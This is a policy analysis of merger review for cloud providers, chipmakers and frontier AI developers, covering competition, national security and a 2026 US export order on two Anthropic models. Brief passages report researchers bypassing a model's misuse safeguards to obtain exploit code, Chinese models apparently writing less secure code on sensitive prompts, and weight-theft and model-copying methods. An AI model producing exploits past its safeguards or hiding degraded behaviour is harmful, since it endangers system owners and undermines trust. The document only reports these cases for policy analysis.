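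Giving a rival worse service can be profitable even when refusing to serve it is not. Suppose the provider delivers new chips to the rival a few months late. Switching providers is slow and expensive, so the rival moves little of its work and cuts its spending by only $500 million, which lowers the provider's profit by $150 million. If the delay costs the rival $1 billion in sales, the provider's own developer needs to capture only 30% of them to offset that loss. Deliberately poor service is also harder to prove than a refusal, since a late delivery might be the chipmaker's fault.

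Some companies have restricted supply to rivals, and others have continued it. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. SpaceX sells Anthropic roughly $15 billion of compute a year even though it owns the competing developer xAI. At the margins in the example, cutting Anthropic off would cost SpaceX $4.5 billion in profit. xAI would have to win $9 billion of sales to make up for it, but most of Anthropic's customers would probably go to OpenAI or Google instead.

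The answer depends heavily on where customers would go, so officials need good evidence of this. They can look at what customers did when a service failed or raised its prices. The American licence requirement on two Anthropic models in June 2026 was an unusually useful test, since it should have shown which developers foreign customers turned to. Judges will expect such evidence. In 2018 the Justice Department used a similar calculation to argue that AT&T, which owned a satellite television service, would charge rival services more for Time Warner's channels. The court found that the estimates of how many subscribers would switch were unreliable, and the government lost.

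Profitable foreclosure is grounds for blocking a merger only if it would also harm competition. If four other strong developers remain, customers may hardly notice that one has become weaker. The merger may also bring benefits, since a developer owned by its cloud provider no longer pays a margin on compute and may be able to charge its customers less. Officials have to judge how much of the saving the company would pass on.

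### What FTC staff found in the partnerships

The FTC's study is the best public source on the contracts and internal documents that such a case would use. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand information from companies without suspecting them of breaking the law. The FTC ordered all five companies in the three partnerships to provide their agreements, their reasons for making them, senior managers' analyses of competition, and what they had told other governments. The staff used material supplied up to September 2024 and published their findings in January 2025 without saying which company had written what.

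| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported investment at the time of the study | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's reported spending commitment then | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |
| Position in late 2026 | Exclusivity has ended; Microsoft owns about 27% | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

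The provider invested in the developer, which promised to spend a large part of the money on the provider's cloud. One provider wrote that this limited its risk, because it could resell the data-centre capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money. The developers got discounts that were sometimes much larger than the advertised ones, though the staff didn't know what other big customers had privately negotiated.

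The contracts also restricted how developers could sell their models. At least one developer effectively couldn't release a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers. At least one partnership let the companies place engineers on each other's teams, which one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

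The staff identified three areas of concern.

**Access to inputs.** A provider might keep compute from developers other than its partner, and the deals might concentrate scarce researchers in a few companies. In 2023 one provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Another document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding capacity. These documents show a shortage, which can hurt start-ups even if nobody is trying to exclude them. The staff couldn't tell whether the shortage had continued.

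**Switching costs.** A developer's contract or technology may make it hard to leave its cloud provider. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google each design chips that customers could then use only through that company's cloud, so a developer that left might also have had to rewrite software for different chips.

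**Sensitive information.** At least one provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. One provider could see how many customers its partner had. Providers also sell other companies' models through their clouds, and at least one tracked how often customers chose those models over its own. This tracking gives a provider useful information about competitors that are not its partners.

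Both Republican commissioners voted to publish the study but objected to the section containing these concerns. Ferguson (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025) called it speculation and told readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". The staff had spent less than a year on three partnerships and had said they couldn't analyse the effect on competition. Holyoak (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2025) agreed and suggested the agency might later examine whether contracts between these companies restrict free speech.

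Ferguson is right that the study can't support predictions about the whole industry. The staff did not hear from rival developers or customers, whose evidence would be essential in a real case. The study's account of the contract terms is more reliable because it comes from the companies' own documents. But Ferguson also wrote that the FTC must stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers as a way to weaken a competitive threat.

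The agreements have changed since then. Microsoft no longer has exclusive rights at OpenAI, which weakens the concern about contractual lock-in. It also holds ordinary shares instead of a claim on profits that was reportedly capped at $92 billion. But Anthropic has committed to pay its two partners for far more computing capacity, which gives it less reason to use other providers. It isn't public whether the restrictions on releasing models or the rights to confidential information are still in force, and they are hard to trace because the staff's account doesn't say which agreements contained them.

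### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face is now under competition review. Neither company is clearly a frontier developer or a cloud provider, but the deal raises the same problem as a cloud provider's purchase of a developer. Nvidia controls an input that most AI companies need, and it is buying a business that its competitors also rely on.

Hugging Face's model-sharing platform has more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million developers as users, according to 方's *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy the company, paying shareholders $11.9 billion and setting aside up to $1 billion in shares to keep employees.

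The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report that Stan cites. These questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, by 鲍, says officials are also examining Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. They want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors.

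Nvidia could harm rival chipmakers through Hugging Face without removing anything from the site. Hugging Face also maintains widely used software for running models on different companies' chips. Nvidia could have its engineers prepare each new model for its own chips first and for AMD's or Google's later. If a model worked immediately on Nvidia's chips but badly on others, developers would have a reason to keep buying from Nvidia. Nvidia would also learn which models were becoming popular and perhaps which chips people used to run them.

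The financial incentive is stronger than in the cloud example because Hugging Face's revenue is only about $150 million a year. If Nvidia sold an extra $1 billion of chips at an illustrative 50% margin, it would earn $500 million, more than three times Hugging Face's annual revenue. That profit could outweigh the loss of many of the site's paying customers.

Nvidia's ability to cause harm is less certain. Anyone can copy an openly published model to another site, and large chipmakers can write their own software. If Nvidia made the platform noticeably worse for its rivals' customers, some developers would leave, but others might stay because a site becomes more useful as more people publish on it. The Justice Department would need to estimate how many would leave. The European Commission found that Run:ai's customers had enough alternatives, but a library of 3 million models may have no comparable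 alternative.

Nvidia responds that Hugging Face will continue to work with other cloud and chip providers, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Nvidia also presents the platform as an open alternative to closed systems such as OpenAI's. This argument has some merit. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, so it has good reason to keep many free models available. But it has much less reason to make those models run well on AMD's chips.

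In Europe, competition concerns overlap with a wish for more control over technology. Hugging Face is based in New York, but its founders are French, and European developers such as Mistral publish models on it. Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) raised the possibility that the deal would benefit Europe. Free models help European companies run AI on their own computers, but those companies would gain less independence if the platform made Nvidia's chips the only practical choice.

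In a 2024 opinion on generative AI, France's competition authority warned about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and about the company's investments in specialist cloud providers such as CoreWeave. The authority's separate antitrust investigation of Nvidia was almost complete in July 2026, according to Stanciuc's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026). That case concerns Nvidia's past conduct, so a decision against the company wouldn't block the purchase. However, its findings about Nvidia's market power could help anyone reviewing the deal.

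No European authority has publicly opened a merger review. The deal does not meet the main EU test, so the Commission might need the kind of referral that Nvidia is challenging in the Run:ai case. If the Commission received the case and Nvidia notified the deal in 2027, the new guidelines would apply.

The American review was still at an early stage in late October. 方 reported that the Justice Department had announced neither a legal challenge nor a second request. The department doesn't normally publish its second requests, so it could have issued one without announcing it. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. That leaves enough time for an in-depth investigation, which suggests that the company considered one possible.

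### Is the industry becoming more concentrated?

The answer differs between models and compute. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give an HHI of 2,770, far above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so its estimates need checking against other data, but even sizeable errors would leave the market highly concentrated.

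The same estimates show strong competition. In 2023 OpenAI had a 50% share, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which gives an HHI of about 2,700 for the three. Over the next two years the index hardly moved, but OpenAI lost almost half its share and Anthropic overtook it. A merger between any two of these companies would deserve close scrutiny because it would end the rivalry that changed their positions. The figures give less cause for concern when a cloud provider without a strong model of its own buys one of these companies.

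Newcomers can still reach the frontier, or come close. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it had a competitive model within two years. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research or the purchase of chips. But xAI was losing about $1 billion a month by the time SpaceX bought it, and few founders could raise that much. Building a more advanced model also costs much more than matching an existing one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost nearly $1 billion and that the figure might reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

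The three largest cloud providers contribute about 1,410 points to the HHI for cloud computing, by Synergy's figures. The remaining 38% of spending is spread over many smaller companies and adds little, so the total is probably below 1,800. Specialists such as CoreWeave have grown quickly, Oracle has become a major supplier to OpenAI, and SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic. The market for AI chips is much more concentrated. Nvidia dominates it, although AMD has won contracts worth billions of dollars, and Google and Broadcom design a competing chip together.

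Some of this new supply is less independent than it looks. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave, and SpaceX competes with the developer it supplies. The FTC's evidence of a severe shortage dates from 2023 and 2024, so officials reviewing a new deal would need current figures on waiting times, spare capacity and the prices developers actually pay.

Falling prices are the strongest evidence that competition is benefiting customers. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Better chips and more efficient software account for part of the drop and would have lowered costs even with less competition. Developers passed on so much of the saving because customers could easily switch, and a merger could weaken that pressure while prices continued to fall. To judge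 a merger's effect, officials would have to estimate how much faster prices would have fallen without it.

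## Testing a deal's effect on national security

Investment screening laws largely leave "national security" undefined, and officials have no index for measuring it as the HHI measures market concentration. Claims that a merger would endanger the country, or that the country needs the merger, are therefore hard to check. A reviewer can make either claim testable by naming a particular harm or benefit, explaining how the merger would cause it, and comparing the result with what would happen if the companies stayed separate. For instance, a developer's poor protection of its models counts against a takeover only if the takeover would make the problem worse.

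CFIUS's formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence also works for purely domestic deals if officials count thieves and power cuts as threats, as well as investors. Officials should look for five harms when a cloud provider buys a frontier developer.

| Possible harm | Documents to ask for | What would show the fear to be unfounded |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or leaks model weights | A list of every place that holds a copy and everyone with access; reports of break-ins and of outside security tests; the plan for joining the two companies' systems | The merger adds no copies and no people with access, and skilled outside testers have failed to extract the weights |
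| A failure at one facility stops many services | A map of which services run where; outage reports; results of emergency drills; plans to close or combine sites | The company has recently moved the model's work to a distant site in a drill and will keep the spare capacity |
| The company stops serving a government user | Government contracts, usage policies, suspension clauses and letters about past disputes | The user has tested a replacement, or holds its own copy of the model and the right to run it |
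| A foreign government or investor gains leverage | Shareholder lists, side letters, loans, revenue by country, and the locations of data centres and key staff | No foreign party can see sensitive information or do the company serious financial damage |
| Defence buyers lose an alternative supplier | Bids for recent contracts, security accreditations and subcontracts | Several other suppliers hold the same accreditations and have bid for the same work |

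### How weights leak

A thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place, so the owner may not notice. A popular model is also hard to secure, because every data centre that runs it needs a copy. RAND, an American research institute, described 38 methods of attack in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from bribing employees to tampering with hardware. It advised developers to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems.

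A takeover could reduce the risk of model theft. If Amazon bought Anthropic and took its models off Google's and Microsoft's clouds, thieves would have fewer places to steal them from. Government customers would also have fewer places to get the models, which would make them more dependent on Amazon.

The months after closing are probably the most dangerous, because the companies connect their networks and give each other's engineers access. A buyer can also inherit a break-in, as Marriott did when it bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016. Two years later, Marriott discovered that hackers had been in Starwood's reservation system since 2014. The buyer should search the developer's systems for intruders before connecting them to its own, and the integration plan should say who will get access to the model weights, and when.

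### When the service stops

In October 2025 a software fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world, including the British tax authority's website, for much of a day. A merger makes such a failure worse if the buyer moves the developer's models into data centres that already run other systems for the same government customers. A ministry could then lose access to its records and, at the same time, to the AI tools its staff would use to cope without them.

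A developer that rents from several providers is safer only if it can shift work between them, and drills that test this are better evidence than a list of contracts. Anthropic has four suppliers, but moving work between them can mean adapting its software to different chips, and the other data centres may be full.

A supplier can also stop serving a government deliberately. It may object to how an agency uses the model, as Anthropic did before the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, or it may be in a dispute over money. A company that owns both the model and the cloud can threaten to withdraw one to win a dispute about the other. But a cloud provider with billions of dollars in government contracts has more to lose from a refusal than an independent developer does. A takeover might therefore make refusals less likely, perhaps by removing the developer's limits on military use. A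 merger reviewer can't settle whether that is an improvement, because it is a political question.

### Foreign leverage and defence suppliers

A merger between two American companies can give a foreign government leverage over them without giving it any shares. A large cloud provider runs data centres in dozens of countries and needs permits and electricity in all of them. If it bought a developer, a government that disliked the developer's models could threaten the provider's local business. Meta was in a similar position when China ordered it to give up Manus, because Meta earned so much from Chinese advertisers. An agency other than CFIUS would have to identify this risk.

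AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) recommends that Europe gain leverage of this kind. If American developers needed European data centres and customers, the US government would lose more by cutting off Europe's access to American models. An American reviewer would have to list that dependence as a vulnerability, even though a European ministry would see it as insurance.

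To assess a deal's effect on defence, the reviewer should count the suppliers that could do the work now. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If Google bought Anthropic, those four suppliers would become three, though the Pentagon has already excluded Anthropic. The Pentagon could lose more if the deal reduced access to cloud services. Few providers run data centres approved for classified work, and a provider that bought one developer might stop hosting the others there. If the developer had never sought defence contracts and the provider promised to keep hosting the developer's rivals, the Pentagon would lose little.

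### Measuring dependence

Strategic dependence is a state's reliance on a supplier it could not replace in time if the supplier withdrew the service, made it worse or used it as leverage. A rough measure is the share of work that depends on the supplier, multiplied by the time needed to restore that work.

Suppose a ministry runs half its AI workload on one developer's model, and the cloud provider that hosts the model cuts the developer off. If the developer can move to another cloud in 3 months, the ministry loses half its workload for those 3 months, which equals 1.5 months of its total workload. If the provider has bought the developer and ended the option to move, the ministry has to replace the model, which takes 12 months, and it loses the equivalent of 6 months. The merger makes the loss from a cut-off four times as large.

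The result depends as much on the ministry as on the companies. If the ministry keeps a second developer's model ready and can switch to it in two weeks, it loses about a quarter of a month with or without the merger. Keeping a second model ready may cost the public less than blocking a useful merger would.

The measure leaves out how likely a cut-off is. In the example, the expected loss would stay the same if the merger made a cut-off a quarter as likely, and a provider might well be slower to cut off its own subsidiary than an outside customer. The measure also treats all work alike, though a week without help drafting letters matters much less than a week without software that detects intruders. The real loss is smaller if staff can do some of the work by hand or the service returns gradually. If every other customer is looking for a replacement at the same time, finding one may take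 longer than 12 months.

The measure also does not capture the provider's leverage. A ministry that would lose six months of work if the provider cut it off is likely to accept a higher price or worse terms, so the provider may never cut anyone off.

### The American order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government caused a cut-off of this kind by restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates.

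| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce allows a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the restriction |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available worldwide again |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the restriction through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it needs an export licence. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is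 an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain or use an item.

The order covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that day that the company's other models remained available.

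The order's legal basis was doubtful, partly because using a model on an American server may not be an export. Four members of Congress from both parties also asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none for this kind of letter (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

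The evidence is also disputed. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic tested several other models, including weaker ones of its own, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives Commerce's view that Anthropic did not respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Kessler said the government had relied on its own assessment of the risks, but it has not published that assessment, so outsiders have only the tests run by Anthropic, which wanted its product available again.

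Amazon's part in this matters for merger review because it is Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. Its chief executive reportedly took the researchers' findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). If Amazon had owned Anthropic outright, the researchers would have reported the flaw to their own management. The company might have fixed it quietly and avoided the shutdown, or the government might never have heard of a serious problem. A reviewer should ask who outside the merged company would still have the access and the motive to find such flaws.

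The restriction ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to powerful new models, share information about misuse and provide compute for government testing. Lutnick had reserved the right to change the terms of the partial release "at any time", and Kessler later reminded developers that his bureau still has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

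### What the shutdown meant for allies

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported a British MP's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and few organisations could have come to rely on it. Even if a ministry had moved half its AI workload to the model, it would have lost at most nine days' worth of its total AI workload during the 18 days without it. The ministry could also have gone back to an older Anthropic model or used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers considered comparable.

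Cyber defence was the exception, because Mythos 5 had no close substitute for finding flaws in software. The EU's cybersecurity agency had just negotiated access to the model, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. More than 100 American and allied security experts asked Washington to lift the restriction.

The political effect was larger. Nolan cites EU figures showing that the bloc relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) points to earlier cut-offs, such as Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. The council thinks hosting American services in French data centres might help France negotiate, but would not stop Washington from ordering a shutdown.

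If the council is right, a merger between an American developer and an American cloud provider does little to change this risk for an ally, because moving to another American cloud doesn't help the developer when the US government issues the order. An American purchase of the French developer Mistral would matter much more, even though Mistral's models are weaker, because Europe would lose an alternative outside American control.

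An allied government should also find out whether it can get access to models in future. The Trump administration has written a framework for reviewing new models early. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that officials had not released the framework and that it was unclear whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

### American companies and Chinese open models

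On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two Republican chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

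Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the committees' study of three companies. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. DoorDash has made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models.

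These companies are much less exposed to a sudden cut-off than Anthropic's foreign customers were. Airbnb runs its copies on computers in the United States, and Alibaba can't switch them off. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Because the old model would keep working during those six months, the dependence measure would record no lost work.

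A company that builds its products around one family of Chinese models depends on future versions of those models. The committees found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Under such limits, the company would have to pay, switch or fall behind. The comparison with Huawei is weak on the cost of replacement, but the chairmen have a better argument about tracing the models. A model can pass through several products under new names, which makes it harder for an engineer to find than a radio on a mast.

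A model may also have hidden faults that running it on an American server does not fix. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

The report bears directly on SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which was completed in August. The purchase might have brought a model with Chinese origins into a company that does classified work, or it might lead Cursor to replace Moonshot's model with xAI's Grok, ending the dependence. A reviewer could have asked for a list of the base models in Cursor's products and a date for replacing any that worried the Pentagon. The public learned where Composer 2 came from only after an independent developer identified the base model, so a reviewer can't assume that a company's marketing will disclose a base model's origins.

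The chairmen recommend a standard for tracing where models come from and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, with narrow exceptions (Smalley, 2026, in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Such a ban would give SpaceX a strong reason to make the change. They also want an American alternative, since the best American open model ranked tenth in the comparison they used, behind six Chinese ones. It isn't obvious that mergers would produce one. A cloud provider profits from free models because customers rent its computers to run them, but if it buys a developer of closed models, free models could also reduce its sales.

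### The security case for larger companies

A merged company may protect its models better than two separate ones. It can close duplicate sites, store model weights in fewer places and apply one set of rules to physical and software security. It can also spread the cost of a good security team over more products. This argument is strong for a developer with heavy losses, as xAI had before SpaceX bought it, because such a company may cut spending on anything that doesn't help it release its next model.

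The claim that a merger would improve security is weaker for OpenAI or Anthropic, which can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors. They can also get much of the benefit by contract. A developer can require its cloud provider to keep the weights in specified buildings, limit who enters them and let outsiders test the defences. The merging companies should have to explain why they haven't already agreed to such terms. A good explanation might be that the provider won't redesign its data centres for a customer that could leave. Supporting evidence would include engineers' proposals that the companies rejected for that reason, and a security budget in the merger plan that is larger than the two existing budgets combined.

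Larger companies are also more attractive targets. If one company holds the model weights, the customers' data and the cloud's administrative systems, an intruder who gets deep enough into its network could reach all three. RAND thought developers would need government help to resist attacks by the most capable states, and a takeover by a cloud provider doesn't provide that help.

The claim that America needs larger companies to stay ahead of China rests on the cost of compute. American companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres, chips and computing power in 2026, according to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026), and only a few can afford a large share of that. America's lead is also short. In September an American developer reported that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview,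 which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A merger that gave an American developer much more compute could be valuable to the armed forces even if it extended the lead by only a few months.

But scale alone hasn't been enough. Meta planned to spend $125 billion in 2026, yet AI Frontiers judged in June that Meta's models still didn't match OpenAI's or Anthropic's. China has also progressed without relying on a single national champion. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. Some of their progress came from copying American models. Federal investigators found that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect those models' answers and train their own models on them. Better checks on accounts would do more to prevent this copying than a larger data centre would.

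A developer can also get compute without a merger, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, so the parties would have to show what ownership adds. The most plausible benefit is closer collaboration on chips and models, since a company may share unreleased designs with a subsidiary but not with a customer. Google designs both in-house and has done well. However, partners can place engineers on each other's teams, so even this collaboration doesn't always require a takeover.

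A reviewer could ask for the compute each company expects to have over the next two years, with and without the deal. If most of the increase comes from contracts the developer has already signed, the merger isn't responsible for that part. If the buyer would move chips from other American developers to the one it is acquiring, the country gains much less than the merged company does.

### Proposals for protecting developers

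Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. On that view, a promise of better security is a poor reason to approve a merger, because the government should insist on better security from every developer anyway.

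*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a scale of hazard levels for AI models, each with its own required safeguards, much as the Energy Department classifies nuclear facilities. A merger would make these safeguards easier to apply, because a single owner can decide who guards the building, who monitors the chips and who pays, while a separate developer and cloud provider have to agree on these things. The reviewer should still check whether the stricter rules would cover the whole site or only the rooms with the most dangerous models, because the cloud provider's other customers also have staff and software there.

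The framework would also place independent examiners inside developers. After a merger, the same examiners could see both the model and the data centre, so they would be less likely to miss a weakness between the two. But they would have fewer outside sources to compare with the company's account. An independent cloud provider can tell an examiner that a developer ignored a warning, as Amazon's researchers might have done in June. A subsidiary's engineers risk their jobs if they do the same, so protection for employees who report problems would become more important.

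Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that tests claims about dangerous models and can order limited emergency measures, with an eventual path to mutual recognition among allies. A merger might make narrower measures possible, because a cloud provider knows more about its business customers than a chatbot company knows about someone who signs up with an email address. The merged company might be able to block some foreign organisations without shutting out everyone, though it would still struggle to establish the nationality of a customer's individual employees. Rasser's agency would also find it harder to act against the merged company, because officials would know that a mistaken shutdown could disrupt far more of the economy.

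The House chairmen recommend more sharing of information about threats. After a merger, the cloud business could compare its payment and network records with the developer's to find accounts that were copying the developer's models. Independent companies can also share warnings about suspicious accounts, and those warnings protect more developers. A provider that owned one developer might be slower to warn the others, so a reviewer who accepts better detection as a benefit of the merger should ask whether the company will keep sharing what it finds with other developers.

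## Reaching one decision from several reviews

No authority combines the reviews of a merger into a single decision. Each reviewing authority applies its own legal test and can stop the deal by itself, so the companies need approval from all of them. The companies also do most of the coordinating. Their merger agreement lists the approvals they must have before closing and sets an outside date, after which either side can end the agreement.

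### When authorities disagree

In April 2023 the CMA prohibited Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. The European Commission approved the same deal in May, with conditions, and in July an American judge refused to halt it. Microsoft didn't close the deal until October, after rewriting it to satisfy the CMA.

Within one jurisdiction, the law may settle which concern prevails. A British minister can direct the CMA to act, or not to act, if necessary to address a national security risk. In the EU, only the Commission can decide whether a deal above its thresholds harms competition, but a member state can prohibit the deal to protect public security. It can't allow a deal that the Commission has prohibited, even on security grounds.

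American law has no such ranking. *National Security and Competition* (2024), a law journal article, notes that companies in some defence mergers have asked courts to weigh the merger's effect on competition against its effect on security. But courts judge mergers under the Clayton Act by their effect on competition, so security arguments usually carry more weight earlier, when officials decide whether to sue and on what terms to settle.

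The conditions attached to different approvals can also conflict. The Commission might require a merged company to give rival developers fair access to its data centres and appoint a trustee in Brussels to check compliance, while CFIUS might bar foreigners from seeing the records the trustee needs. The companies should show each authority the other's draft conditions before they accept either set.

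### A calendar for one takeover

Suppose a Japanese cloud company that trains its own models signs an agreement on Friday 29 January 2027 to buy an American frontier developer. The developer has subsidiaries in Britain and Germany, and the deal is large enough to need every approval in the table. All the authorities accept complete filings the following Monday, 1 February.

| Review | Deadline if the first stage is enough | Deadline after every ordinary extension |
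|---|---|---|
| US merger control | 30 days: 3 March | No fixed limit |
| CFIUS | 45 days: 18 March | 120 days: 1 June |
| UK merger control | 40 working days: 31 March | About 32 weeks more: mid-November |
| UK investment screening | 30 working days: 15 March | 105 working days: 2 July |
| EU merger control | 25 working days: 8 March | 160 working days: late September |
| German investment screening | 2 months: 1 April | 10 months: 1 December |

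Officials can finish before the first deadline. Most of these review periods pause if the companies are slow to provide information, and refiling can extend a CFIUS case beyond 120 days.

If no authority opened an in-depth review, the closing date would depend on the German deadline, two months after filing. If only the European authorities investigated in depth, it would probably depend on the CMA's review, because Germany uses its longest extensions only in exceptionally difficult cases.

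If American antitrust officials objected, their case would almost certainly finish last. *Antitrust in a Time of Trade War* estimates that they may sue as late as 15 months after signing if they wait for an in-depth British or EU review to end, and that a district court then needs about six months to rule. In the example, the ruling would come in about October 2028. Many deals can't survive that long because the buyer's financing may lapse or the target may lose value, so an authority can stop a merger by delaying it, even without winning a case.

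The FTC used to bring merger cases before its own administrative judge as well as in federal court. It now challenges mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. This recent change may shorten some American cases.

Companies would struggle to start all six clocks on one day. The Commission and the CMA read draft filings first, often for months, and companies seldom want to discuss a deal with so many officials before they sign. The European clocks therefore tend to start well after the American ones. This delay can cause a problem because American clearance lasts only a year. If the HSR waiting period expired on 3 March 2027 and the last foreign approval came after 3 March 2028, the companies would have to file again in the United States.

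### What authorities can tell one another

The HSR Act bars American officials from giving a company's filing to a foreign authority without the company's consent. Officials can still compare timetables, public information and their general thinking about the market. Companies usually sign waivers that let the authorities exchange documents, because they want the reviews to finish together and the remedies to be compatible. CFIUS can share a company's information with other American agencies and with allied governments, but only for national security purposes.

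Waivers also make it harder for a company to give each authority a different account. The buyer might tell antitrust officials that the developer has plenty of strong rivals, and tell security officials that losing it would seriously harm the country. Both claims could be true, but a reviewer who has seen only one of the filings won't know to ask whether they are consistent. A waiver should therefore cover the security filing as well as the competition filings.

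State attorneys general can sue under the Clayton Act but have no right to see the federal HSR filing. In 2025, Washington and Colorado passed laws that require some companies to send the state attorney general a copy.

### Nvidia and Arm

In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy the British chip designer Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm licenses its processor designs to companies throughout the industry, including many of Nvidia's competitors. The CMA reported in August 2021 that Nvidia could restrict those competitors' access to the designs. It considered Nvidia's promise to keep licensing them inadequate and rejected it.

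British ministers had also intervened on national security grounds, saying that Arm's technology was so widespread that the country's security depended on it being available and reliable. In November 2021 they ordered an in-depth investigation of both competition and security. The Commission had opened an in-depth review in October, and the FTC sued in December, with an administrative trial due the following August. Nvidia and SoftBank dropped the deal in February 2022, nearly 17 months after signing it. SoftBank kept the $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance.

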